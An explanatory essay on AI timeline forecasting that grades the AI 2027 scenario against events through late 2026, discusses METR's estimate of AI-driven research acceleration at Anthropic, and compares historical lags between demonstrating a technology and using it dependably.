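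Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario came out, after staying at 2027 for about three years, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. He said the scenario kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

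A delay of a year or two would not be surprising given the authors' own odds. But the title can suggest a simpler reading, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings.

### The first grades

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gave each quantity a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity is changing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

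| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Revenue was among the categories that did best against the scenario's predictions. The SWE-bench score was one of the worst, rising only 2.5 points when the scenario had predicted 13. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original AI 2027 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the published graph, which contained an error.

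The overall figure was about 65%. It is an average of the categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. Either way, the written descriptions of 2025 held up better than the numbers. Agents appeared on schedule but failed often and struggled to find regular users, so AI 2027 was right to distinguish between demonstrating agents and using them dependably.

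The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift in AI software research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. This is a good argument, because all of the scenario's events in 2027 depend on AI speeding up its own development.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied that the grade was so low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had thought that AI made research 10% faster in April 2025 and would make it 20% faster by the end of the year. If the true figures were 2% and 12%, the speedup grew by ten percentage points, as they predicted. But measured from their original starting point of 10%, it grew by only two points, which is 20% of the predicted pace.

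The reply is right about the rate of growth, but growth from a lower starting point still takes longer to reach the same level. The authors later accepted that events were behind the scenario's schedule in this respect. They also pointed out that nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the prediction and the grade were educated guesses. METR's trial, which found that AI tools slowed developers down in early 2025, was one of the few measurements they had.

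In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench. But revenue was also ahead of the scenario, and Anthropic's third-quarter sales, equivalent to $68 billion a year, have since passed the $55 billion that the scenario gives for the end of 2026.

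### From a pace to a date

If the scenario places an event 24 months ahead and events move at 65% of its pace, the event arrives after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). At 75%, it arrives after 32 months. The waiting-time ratio, meaning the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, is 1 divided by the pace, or about 1.5 at 65% and 1.3 at 75%.

The AI Futures Project made the same calculation in February. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

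The calculation works only if the pace stays constant. Suppose the scenario places an event 24 months after its start, but for the first 16 months progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace and so covers only 12 months of it. If the pace then doubles to 150%, the remaining 12 months take only eight, and the event arrives on time. AI that speeds up AI research could cause such a speedup, so a grade based on the early months can't rule out the predicted date.

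### Later dates, then earlier ones

At the end of 2025, the team began forecasting a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. This is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point and still keep every engineer, because engineers and AI together may do better than AI alone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
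|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The later dates came from a new model, published in December 2025. It extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached a length the authors thought an Automated Coder would need, such as three years at 80% success. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," Kokotajlo wrote, and he told readers to expect the milestones around 2030, according to The Independent. The Irish Examiner's headline, "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", was typical of coverage in January 2026.

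By April the team had reversed direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR had published a revised version of its time horizons with a faster trend, and that new models had kept up with it. Based on this data, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the required horizon from three years to one, a judgment he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes made his forecast date earlier.

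The August update added two methods, because it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or even whether any finite one would be enough. One extends the trend in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extends coding uplift, and its simple version takes one line. If uplift is now u, the part of it above 1 doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of U, then:

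months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, until May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be 15 months, until November 2027. In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten as AI automates more of the work.

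Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting similar dates with all three methods. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same person chose the inputs for each, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland's own range was wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

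The August update also made the forecasts harder to score by making them conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. If a government or company slows development, a missed date will no longer clearly count as an error.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside study of how much AI was speeding up AI companies' research, based on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

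METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

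| Estimate of the new pace, compared with the old one | |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

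Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include the reasons for the 80% estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

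One way to test the result is to ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to produce it. Capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power. Cotra calculates that if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Cotra's best guess is about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

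Thomas Kwa estimated from the amount of code Anthropic merged that its uplift in the second quarter was only about 2.5. The two figures are just about compatible. If the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumed for coding, an uplift of 2.5 in May becomes 4 in October. An uplift of 10 would require much faster growth. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but workers' reports of their own speed have been wrong before.

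METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

### The forecast of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

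METR's report was the biggest reason. The team calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is about 80% of the increase in METR's 1.9-fold estimate. That would put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a result by November.

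The new dates depend on the method. The model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste, its judgment about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September. Staff members' reports of how much AI helps their work gave mid-2028. Much of the evidence for all these dates comes from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not firmly establish why their earlier model had been wrong.

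### Google DeepMind and the skeptics

A month before METR's report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

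In an interview published on November 29, however, the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He was explaining the lab's recovery. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). AI may have begun to help more since October, but an index is better evidence than an interview remark, even when the company computes the index itself.

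METR's finding could still be right despite Google's steady rate, because Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than Google is. But the difference makes it risky to assume that one company's acceleration applies to the whole industry. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is another reason for caution, though METR thinks it could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

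The writer Zvi Mowshowitz found METR's result unsurprising but disagreed with the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than a possibility. He argued that when progress is accelerating, small errors in the estimated acceleration lead to large errors in the predicted date.

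Others had expected little acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

A reader of Second Thoughts made the more basic objection that AI 2027 contains two stories, one of fairly normal progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap from good benchmark scores to AI that does most office work. Getting the first right is weak evidence for the second. Lifland expects informative evidence to appear before the leap, and METR's report is the kind he had in mind because it concerns the process that is supposed to cause the leap. But METR measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how closely they track broader abilities.

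### What is still behind

A year after publication, AI 2027's dates looked too early, and its authors had moved their own dates later. Twenty months after publication, the quantity with the worst grade may be ahead of schedule. Neither judgment is final, because nobody has yet built a Superhuman AI Researcher. Revenue, which is easy to check, has stayed close to the scenario or ahead of it. Much of the movement in the forecasts comes from changing estimates of uplift, which is hard to check.

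A central path from the original model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. That is far longer than METR can reliably measure, so this prediction may never be tested.

In August, the predictions about how governments, companies and the public respond were still the furthest behind. The Chinese government had not visibly merged the country's AI projects or given them priority access to computing power. However, the scenario's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security can withstand criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI met that standard, because the companies weren't secure against current AI agents.

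The scenario's largest error was in its forecast of public attention to AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports no increase in the survey its authors had chosen to measure this. They suspected that the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter trusted the survey more, arguing that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it.

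## What delayed practical use, and where the cases differ

The table sets one well-known forecast from each of the seven cases beside what happened. A dagger (†) marks entries that depend on definitions.

| Forecast | Demonstration | Dependable use | Wide use | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation: Dostert in 1954, perhaps three to five years | 1954 | 1997, for the gist of a text† | After 2006† | Too early |
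| Self-driving cars: Urmson in 2015, no need for a driver's license by 2019 | 1986 or 2014† | 2020 to 2024, in parts of some cities† | Not yet | Too early |
| Radiology: Hinton in 2016, AI better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | 2017, for one disease† | 2021 to 2026, for second readings of mammograms† | Not yet | Too early |
| Software: Amodei in March 2025, AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 2024† | 2025 to 2026, with human review† | Before dependable use, for coding assistants† | Too early |
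| Ordinary businesses: Altman in January 2025, agents may change companies' output that year | 2024† | 2025, for some coding work only† | Not yet | Too early |
| Mathematics: superforecasters in 2022, Olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025 | Not needed where software checks the proofs† | Not forecast | Too late |
| *AI 2027*: in April 2025, AI better than the best programmers in March 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Undecided |

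The choice of definition can move a date by decades. Counting from the 1986 truck instead of Karpathy's ride in about 2014 adds about 28 years to the lag for cars. The last column also depends on whose forecast is used. Brooks expected no driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2032, so with his forecast the entry for cars would be "too late".

### Rare situations and costly errors

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of a delay caused by rare situations. Most drives include no construction zone, floodwater or stopped school bus, but a mistake around any of these could kill someone. Engineers work through such situations slowly, a process Karpathy calls the "march of nines".

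Machine translation differed in that the systems of the 1960s failed on ordinary sentences, and errors such as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology did not harm readers.

### The expense of checking

People who can't trust an AI's output have to check it, which may take as long as doing the work. Suppose a task takes a person one hour, checking the AI's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good with probability p. If it is bad, the person does the task by hand. The average time is c + (1 − p) hours, which is less than one hour only if c is smaller than p. An AI whose attempts are good half the time therefore saves time only if checking takes less than half an hour.

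This explains much of what went wrong with machine translation in the 1960s, when correcting a machine's translation cost slightly more than translating the text from scratch. In mathematics, c is close to zero because Lean checks the proofs, so even a 3% success rate on Erdős's open problems is useful.

The time spent checking matters less for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. If a client could judge the AI's version in one hour, a success rate of 15.8% would save only about 7% of the time. If checking took no time, the saving would still be only 16%, so the main obstacle is that most of the AI's work isn't good enough.

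### Amdahl's law

A tool that speeds up one task may barely speed up the job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula based on it applies equally well to people:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the work that the tool speeds up, k is how many times as fast that share becomes, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Radiologists in the Vancouver study spent 36% of their time reading images, so f is 0.36. If AI made reading ten times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

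| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part becomes 10 times as fast | That part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Amdahl's law helps explain why hospitals kept hiring radiologists after AI became good at some of their work. It doesn't explain the wait for robotaxis, because driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's job. Some small tasks remain. According to Brooks, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

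The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, so an employer can exceed the limit by reorganizing the work. A company could have some radiologists read scans almost full-time, which would raise f to 90% or more for them. An insurer could drop some of the approvals that delay a claim for days.

When one kind of work becomes faster, people can also do more of it. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast. If the mix of code and other work stays the same, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8. Kwa's model gives 2.8 because, in the model, researchers can replace some of the other work with extra code, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which one to run.

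Reorganizing doesn't help with work that nobody can drop, hand over or replace, such as a procedure on a patient. Reorganizing also costs money before it brings returns, as in the productivity J-curve.

### Rules, liability and equipment

Waymo has no paid driverless rides in London because of rules. Medicare's payment rules and unsettled liability also help explain why American hospitals don't let software issue reports on its own. But these rules don't stop hospitals from using AI. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired many more radiologists since Hinton's forecast.

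Few rules prevent an ordinary company from giving its bookkeeping or advertising to an agent, so regulation can't explain why Altman's forecast came too early. Some rules are themselves responses to a technical fault, as with California's freeway ban, so counting both the fault and the ban as causes would count the same delay twice.

Physical equipment matters most in the stage between dependable use and wide use. Even if Waymo's software were perfect, Americans would have to replace or refit most of their cars before it could do most of their driving. A shortage of cars does not explain the earlier delay. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 its commercial fleet had only about 2,000 vehicles. Offices already have the computers they need, so equipment does not explain the delay there either.

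### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The observation that skills easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years, but abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. Seeing is a hard problem, but we find it easy because our brains are so good at it.

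The founders of AI seem to have made the mistake Moravec described. In their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", they expected ten men to make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues think the organizers trusted human intuition about which tasks are hard. Computers could already do mathematics that few people could, so the organizers had little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder.

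Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has properly tested the paradox. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and some are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find these tasks uninteresting and rarely discuss them. If we ignore them, we are left with tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites.

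Recent tests of computer vision have a similar problem. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about pictures that three people had all answered correctly, then removed the ones that were too easy for models.

The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of the questions when it had three tries at each, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported scores of 96.1% for people and 10.6% for the best model it tested, GPT-5.5, although companies have released stronger models since. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

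Models still fail at many visual tasks that people find easy. But Su's and Kelly's teams both looked for questions that were easy for people and hard for models, so their results can't show that what is easy for people tends to be hard for models.

Robots provide a better test, because someone outside the company chose the tasks. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores that he expected to be too hard for current methods. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots that used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, and most chores required less than nine hours of new training data. Holson had thought that some of the tasks would need force sensors or many-fingered hands, but the robots managed with cameras and simple pincers. He wrote, "I was wrong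 on all those counts," according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

Physical Intelligence blames the paradox on a shortage of data. People write a lot online about mathematics but very little about how hard to press a sponge. When the company trained a standard vision and language model on the same chores without first training it on robot data, the model never succeeded.

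A larger test by the robot maker Figure supports this explanation. In September 2026 Figure reported sending its humanoid robot into 30 rented homes near San Francisco to tidy toys, make beds and fold towels. The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had learned the chores elsewhere but had never seen these homes or objects. A trial failed if any part of the chore was unfinished or a person had to step in for safety. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without pretraining on a large collection of human behavior, it succeeded in only 9%.

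*Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 67% of the time with beds, 62% with towels and 40% with toys. Hart attributes the low score for toys to the difficulty of handling varied objects in a cluttered room, but the length of the task could explain it equally well. The robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, and if it had a 94% chance of success with each, it would finish only about 40% of the time.

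If success at each chore is independent, a household would get all three done on about one visit in six, which is enough for a demonstration but too unreliable for regular use. Some San Francisco residents can already hire a cleaning robot for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households, but experts interviewed for CBS News's *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* said wider adoption would take years.

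Whether a robot is dependable also depends on where it works. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots already deliver food in several cities and pick items in warehouses with more than 99% reliability, while most household and assembly tasks remain in the lab. They consider getting robots to work in new places and with new objects the main bottleneck. A company can arrange a warehouse around its robot, but a family won't do that with its kitchen. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though this matters less because they can work 20 hours a day.

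Whether a task is hard or easy for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for machines. Translating Russian was hard for machines, as it is for most people, but machines became much better around 2012 at recognizing objects, which people do easily. The amount of relevant data and the variety of the setting seem to be better guides. Narayanan adds quick and accurate feedback, which a program can get from millions of chess games but not from millions of legal arguments.

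### The planning fallacy

Some errors come from how people forecast rather than from the work itself. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even when they know that most similar projects ran late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a waiting-time ratio of 1.6. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Their worst-case forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their own worst-case forecast. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

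People seem to underestimate how long work will take because they imagine the steps ahead and ignore how long similar work took before. In a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues, the bias disappeared when people had to connect their past experience to their predictions. *Backward planning* cites similar underestimates for personal, academic and work tasks. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that working in a group makes people even more optimistic.

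The planning fallacy fits Urmson, who was forecasting his own team's work. It may also help explain why outsiders expected too little of AI in mathematics, since observers in Buehler's last experiment overestimated how long other people would take. But Hinton wasn't forecasting his own project, and a typical ratio of 1.6 is far below Dostert's 9 or Simon's 4. A student with a nearly finished thesis knows what remains to be done, whereas Dostert did not know which methods a good translation program would need.

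### Incentives to announce early dates

Buehler and colleagues mention that projects may also run late because their promoters deliberately gave low estimates to win approval. Similarly, an AI leader who promises a product next year can attract money and staff now, and may face few consequences if the product is late. Hutchins suspects that Dostert mainly wanted funds, and Musk had a commercial interest in robotaxis.

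But a motive to exaggerate doesn't prove that someone did. Hassabis also had a company to promote, and his forecast for a Millennium problem was nearly right. People with a reason to be careful can also be wrong. The experts who predicted the result of METR's first trial could earn money for accuracy, yet they expected a large speedup and METR measured a slowdown. Incentives may have more influence on which forecasts become famous than on how accurate they are. The early predictions that people still quote, for example, are an unrepresentative set.

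### Treating a benchmark as the job

A benchmark can mislead forecasters because it leaves out most of the job. CheXNet's test covered a single disease, and SWE-bench's tests passed many fixes that maintainers would reject. Forecasters who treated these scores as the share of a radiologist's or programmer's work that AI could take over would have expected practical use too early.

This mistake is less likely in mathematics, where a correct proof of an open problem is itself a result that mathematicians want. It also can't explain Urmson's forecast, since driving had no popular benchmark and his team was testing cars on real roads.

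### Changing definitions afterwards

Redefining a forecast's terms afterward can hide how wrong it was, though it doesn't delay the technology. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and Amodei said that his forecast about code was true within Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues advise scoring only what a forecaster wrote at the time, because people unconsciously remember themselves as having been right.

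Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" once meant a car, perhaps the family's own, that needed neither a driver on board nor a remote one. The term now usually means a taxi service without a driver in the car. His scoring category "hemming and hawing" covers achievements that look like what companies promised but rely on hidden human help. The category is useful, but it also lets Brooks avoid fully conceding that his forecast for driverless taxis was too cautious. A forecaster can prevent both problems by stating in advance how much human help is allowed.

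### Errors about capability and errors about deployment

People have made both kinds of forecast too early and too late:

| | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecasts | Simon on chess; Hinton on reading images | Superforecasters on the Mathematical Olympiad; Tao on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Deployment forecasts | Dostert on translation; Urmson on cars; Altman on agents in companies | Brooks on taxis in a major city; AI Digest respondents on revenue |

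A deployment forecast can fail for technical reasons, not only because customers or regulators are slow. Urmson's forecast was about everyday use, and it failed mainly because the cars weren't reliable enough.

There are few recorded cases in which an institution clearly delayed the use of a finished product. Waymo's Ojai had to wait about three weeks longer to carry paying passengers in California than in Arizona. Such delays can be much longer, as when factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, but AI has not been useful to most companies for long enough to tell whether it will face similar delays.

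### Where lags are short and where they are long

The cases suggest that lags are short where software can check the results and people can undo the errors, and long where errors injure people or institutions have to change. Coding agents took about two years to become dependable with human review, and mathematicians could use a proof as soon as Lean had checked it. Self-driving cars took six to ten years to go from a convincing demonstration to a public service. Nine years after CheXNet, radiologists still check most of what AI finds.

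Machine translation is the largest exception. Its errors rarely injured anyone and readers could use it without new institutions, but practical use still took 43 years because nobody had a method that worked on ordinary text. Office work is a smaller exception. Many tasks are harmless and easy to redo, but agents still fail at most of them.

Breast screening in Sweden is an exception in the other direction, with a short delay even though a missed cancer can kill. The Swedish trial began using AI in place of most second readings, but not first readings, in April 2021, 15 months after Google's team reported that its AI had beaten radiologists. Even measured to the trial's main result in 2026, the delay was only six years.

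Seven cases are too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Self-driving cars combine dangerous errors, strict rules and expensive equipment, so their history can't show how long any one of these alone would have delayed them. The software, business, mathematics and *AI 2027* cases all involve large language models, so they count as fewer than four independent pieces of evidence. It is also easy to find a pattern in cases whose outcomes are already known.

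Household robots will be a fairer test, because their outcome is still unknown. They can break things or hurt people, and every home is different. If the pattern holds, they will need many years to get from Figure's 56% to work that a family can rely on.

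## What the record implies for estimates of the next few years

Expecting household robots to take years because self-driving cars did is an informal kind of *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster estimates how long a new project will take from how long a group of similar projects took, rather than from the new project's plan.

Kahneman often told a story about a textbook on decision-making that he helped write for Israeli schools in the 1970s. The team, including a member named Seymour Fox, guessed that it needed about two more years, but the book took eight. A few minutes after the guess, Kahneman asked Fox how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

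The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects. A planner looks up how far similar projects missed their estimates and adjusts the new estimate by the typical miss. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that rail projects cost an average of 45% more than planned. The method suits railways because countries have built so many in much the same way.

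AI offers only a few past cases, and they disagree. In an invented example, a company announces in December 2026 that its agent will do a bookkeeper's whole job dependably in two years. The corrected wait depends almost entirely on which earlier forecast seems most similar:

| Earlier forecast | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | Corrected wait for the bookkeeping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dostert on translation | Nearly 9 | About 17 years |
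| Simon on chess | 4 | 8 years |
| Amodei on code | A little over 2 | A little over 4 years |
| Superforecasters on the Mathematical Olympiad | About 0.2 | About 5 months |

Deployment lags vary just as much. Self-driving cars suggest a lag of decades, counting from the 1986 truck, while coding agents suggest about two years, with some of that change taking only months.

Bookkeeping resembles coding because software can check whether the accounts balance. But accounts can balance and still list a payment under the wrong heading, and a wrong tax return can bring a fine, so the lag would probably be longer than for code and much shorter than for cars. A forecaster should make this judgment about causes before looking at the dates, because anyone who picks the class afterwards can defend almost any answer.

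Recent forecasts about AI in general can also serve as a reference class. Todd scored 18 months of them in October 2026 and found that only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own March 2025 projections of where AI would be at the end of 2026 if trends continued were too low. Correcting all forecasts from early 2025 for the optimism of the 1960s would have made most of them worse. Todd's projections were about capabilities, though, so they provide little evidence about lags.

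### Combining a capability date with a lag

Test scores are evidence about when a capability will arrive, but past cases are better evidence about the lag between arrival and dependable use. It therefore helps to forecast the two separately and then combine them. In an invented example, a capability has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, a 40% chance in 2028 and a 30% chance in 2029. The lag is one year with a 50% chance, three years with a 30% chance and eight years with a 20% chance. The table gives the year of dependable use for each combination.

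| Capability arrives | One-year lag (50%) | Three-year lag (30%) | Eight-year lag (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (30%) | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 2028 (40%) | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 2029 (30%) | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |

A one-year lag leads to dependable use by the end of 2030 whenever the capability arrives. A three-year lag does so only if the capability arrives in 2027, and an eight-year lag never does. If the lag doesn't depend on the arrival date, the chance of dependable use by the end of 2030 is:

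0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59

So the chance of dependable use by then is 59%, even though the capability is certain to exist. Adding the most likely lag to the most likely arrival date gives 2029, but the chance of dependable use by the end of that year is only 35%. There is also a 20% chance that dependable use will not come until 2035 or later.

The choice of reference class affects the 59% more than a one-year change in the capability date does. If every capability date were a year earlier, the figure would rise to 71%. With a two-year lag, as for coding agents, it would be 70%. With a lag of six to ten years, as for self-driving cars, it would be zero, because dependable use could not begin before 2033.

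The two dates may also be connected. AI that arrives early because progress is fast might help companies test and install it, which would shorten the lag. But a company that hurries to be first might demonstrate a system with more faults left to fix, which would lengthen the lag. Depending on the connection, the chance in this example could be anywhere from 50%, if three-year lags never followed a 2027 arrival, to 80%, if they always did.

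### Whether lags apply inside AI laboratories

An AI company that uses AI for its own research avoids much of what delayed self-driving cars and AI in radiology. Its staff can use a new model before any customer gets it, without approval from insurers or transport regulators. They can also test many of the results, for example by checking whether a new training method produces a better model for the same computing power.

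Patel bases the forecast of superintelligence by 2030 largely on this argument. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but then watched AI solve one famous mathematical problem after another. Patel thinks AI research suits machines even better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly want to know what works, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already found its main ingredient. Current models are good at connecting existing ideas with great persistence.

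AI companies have adopted their own tools quickly. Patel cites Anthropic's figures, which say that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

Fast adoption doesn't show how much faster research becomes. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Claude surely helps with much of the rest too, so the real speedup could be higher. But by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google's production code, and the company still found no significant speedup in its AI progress.

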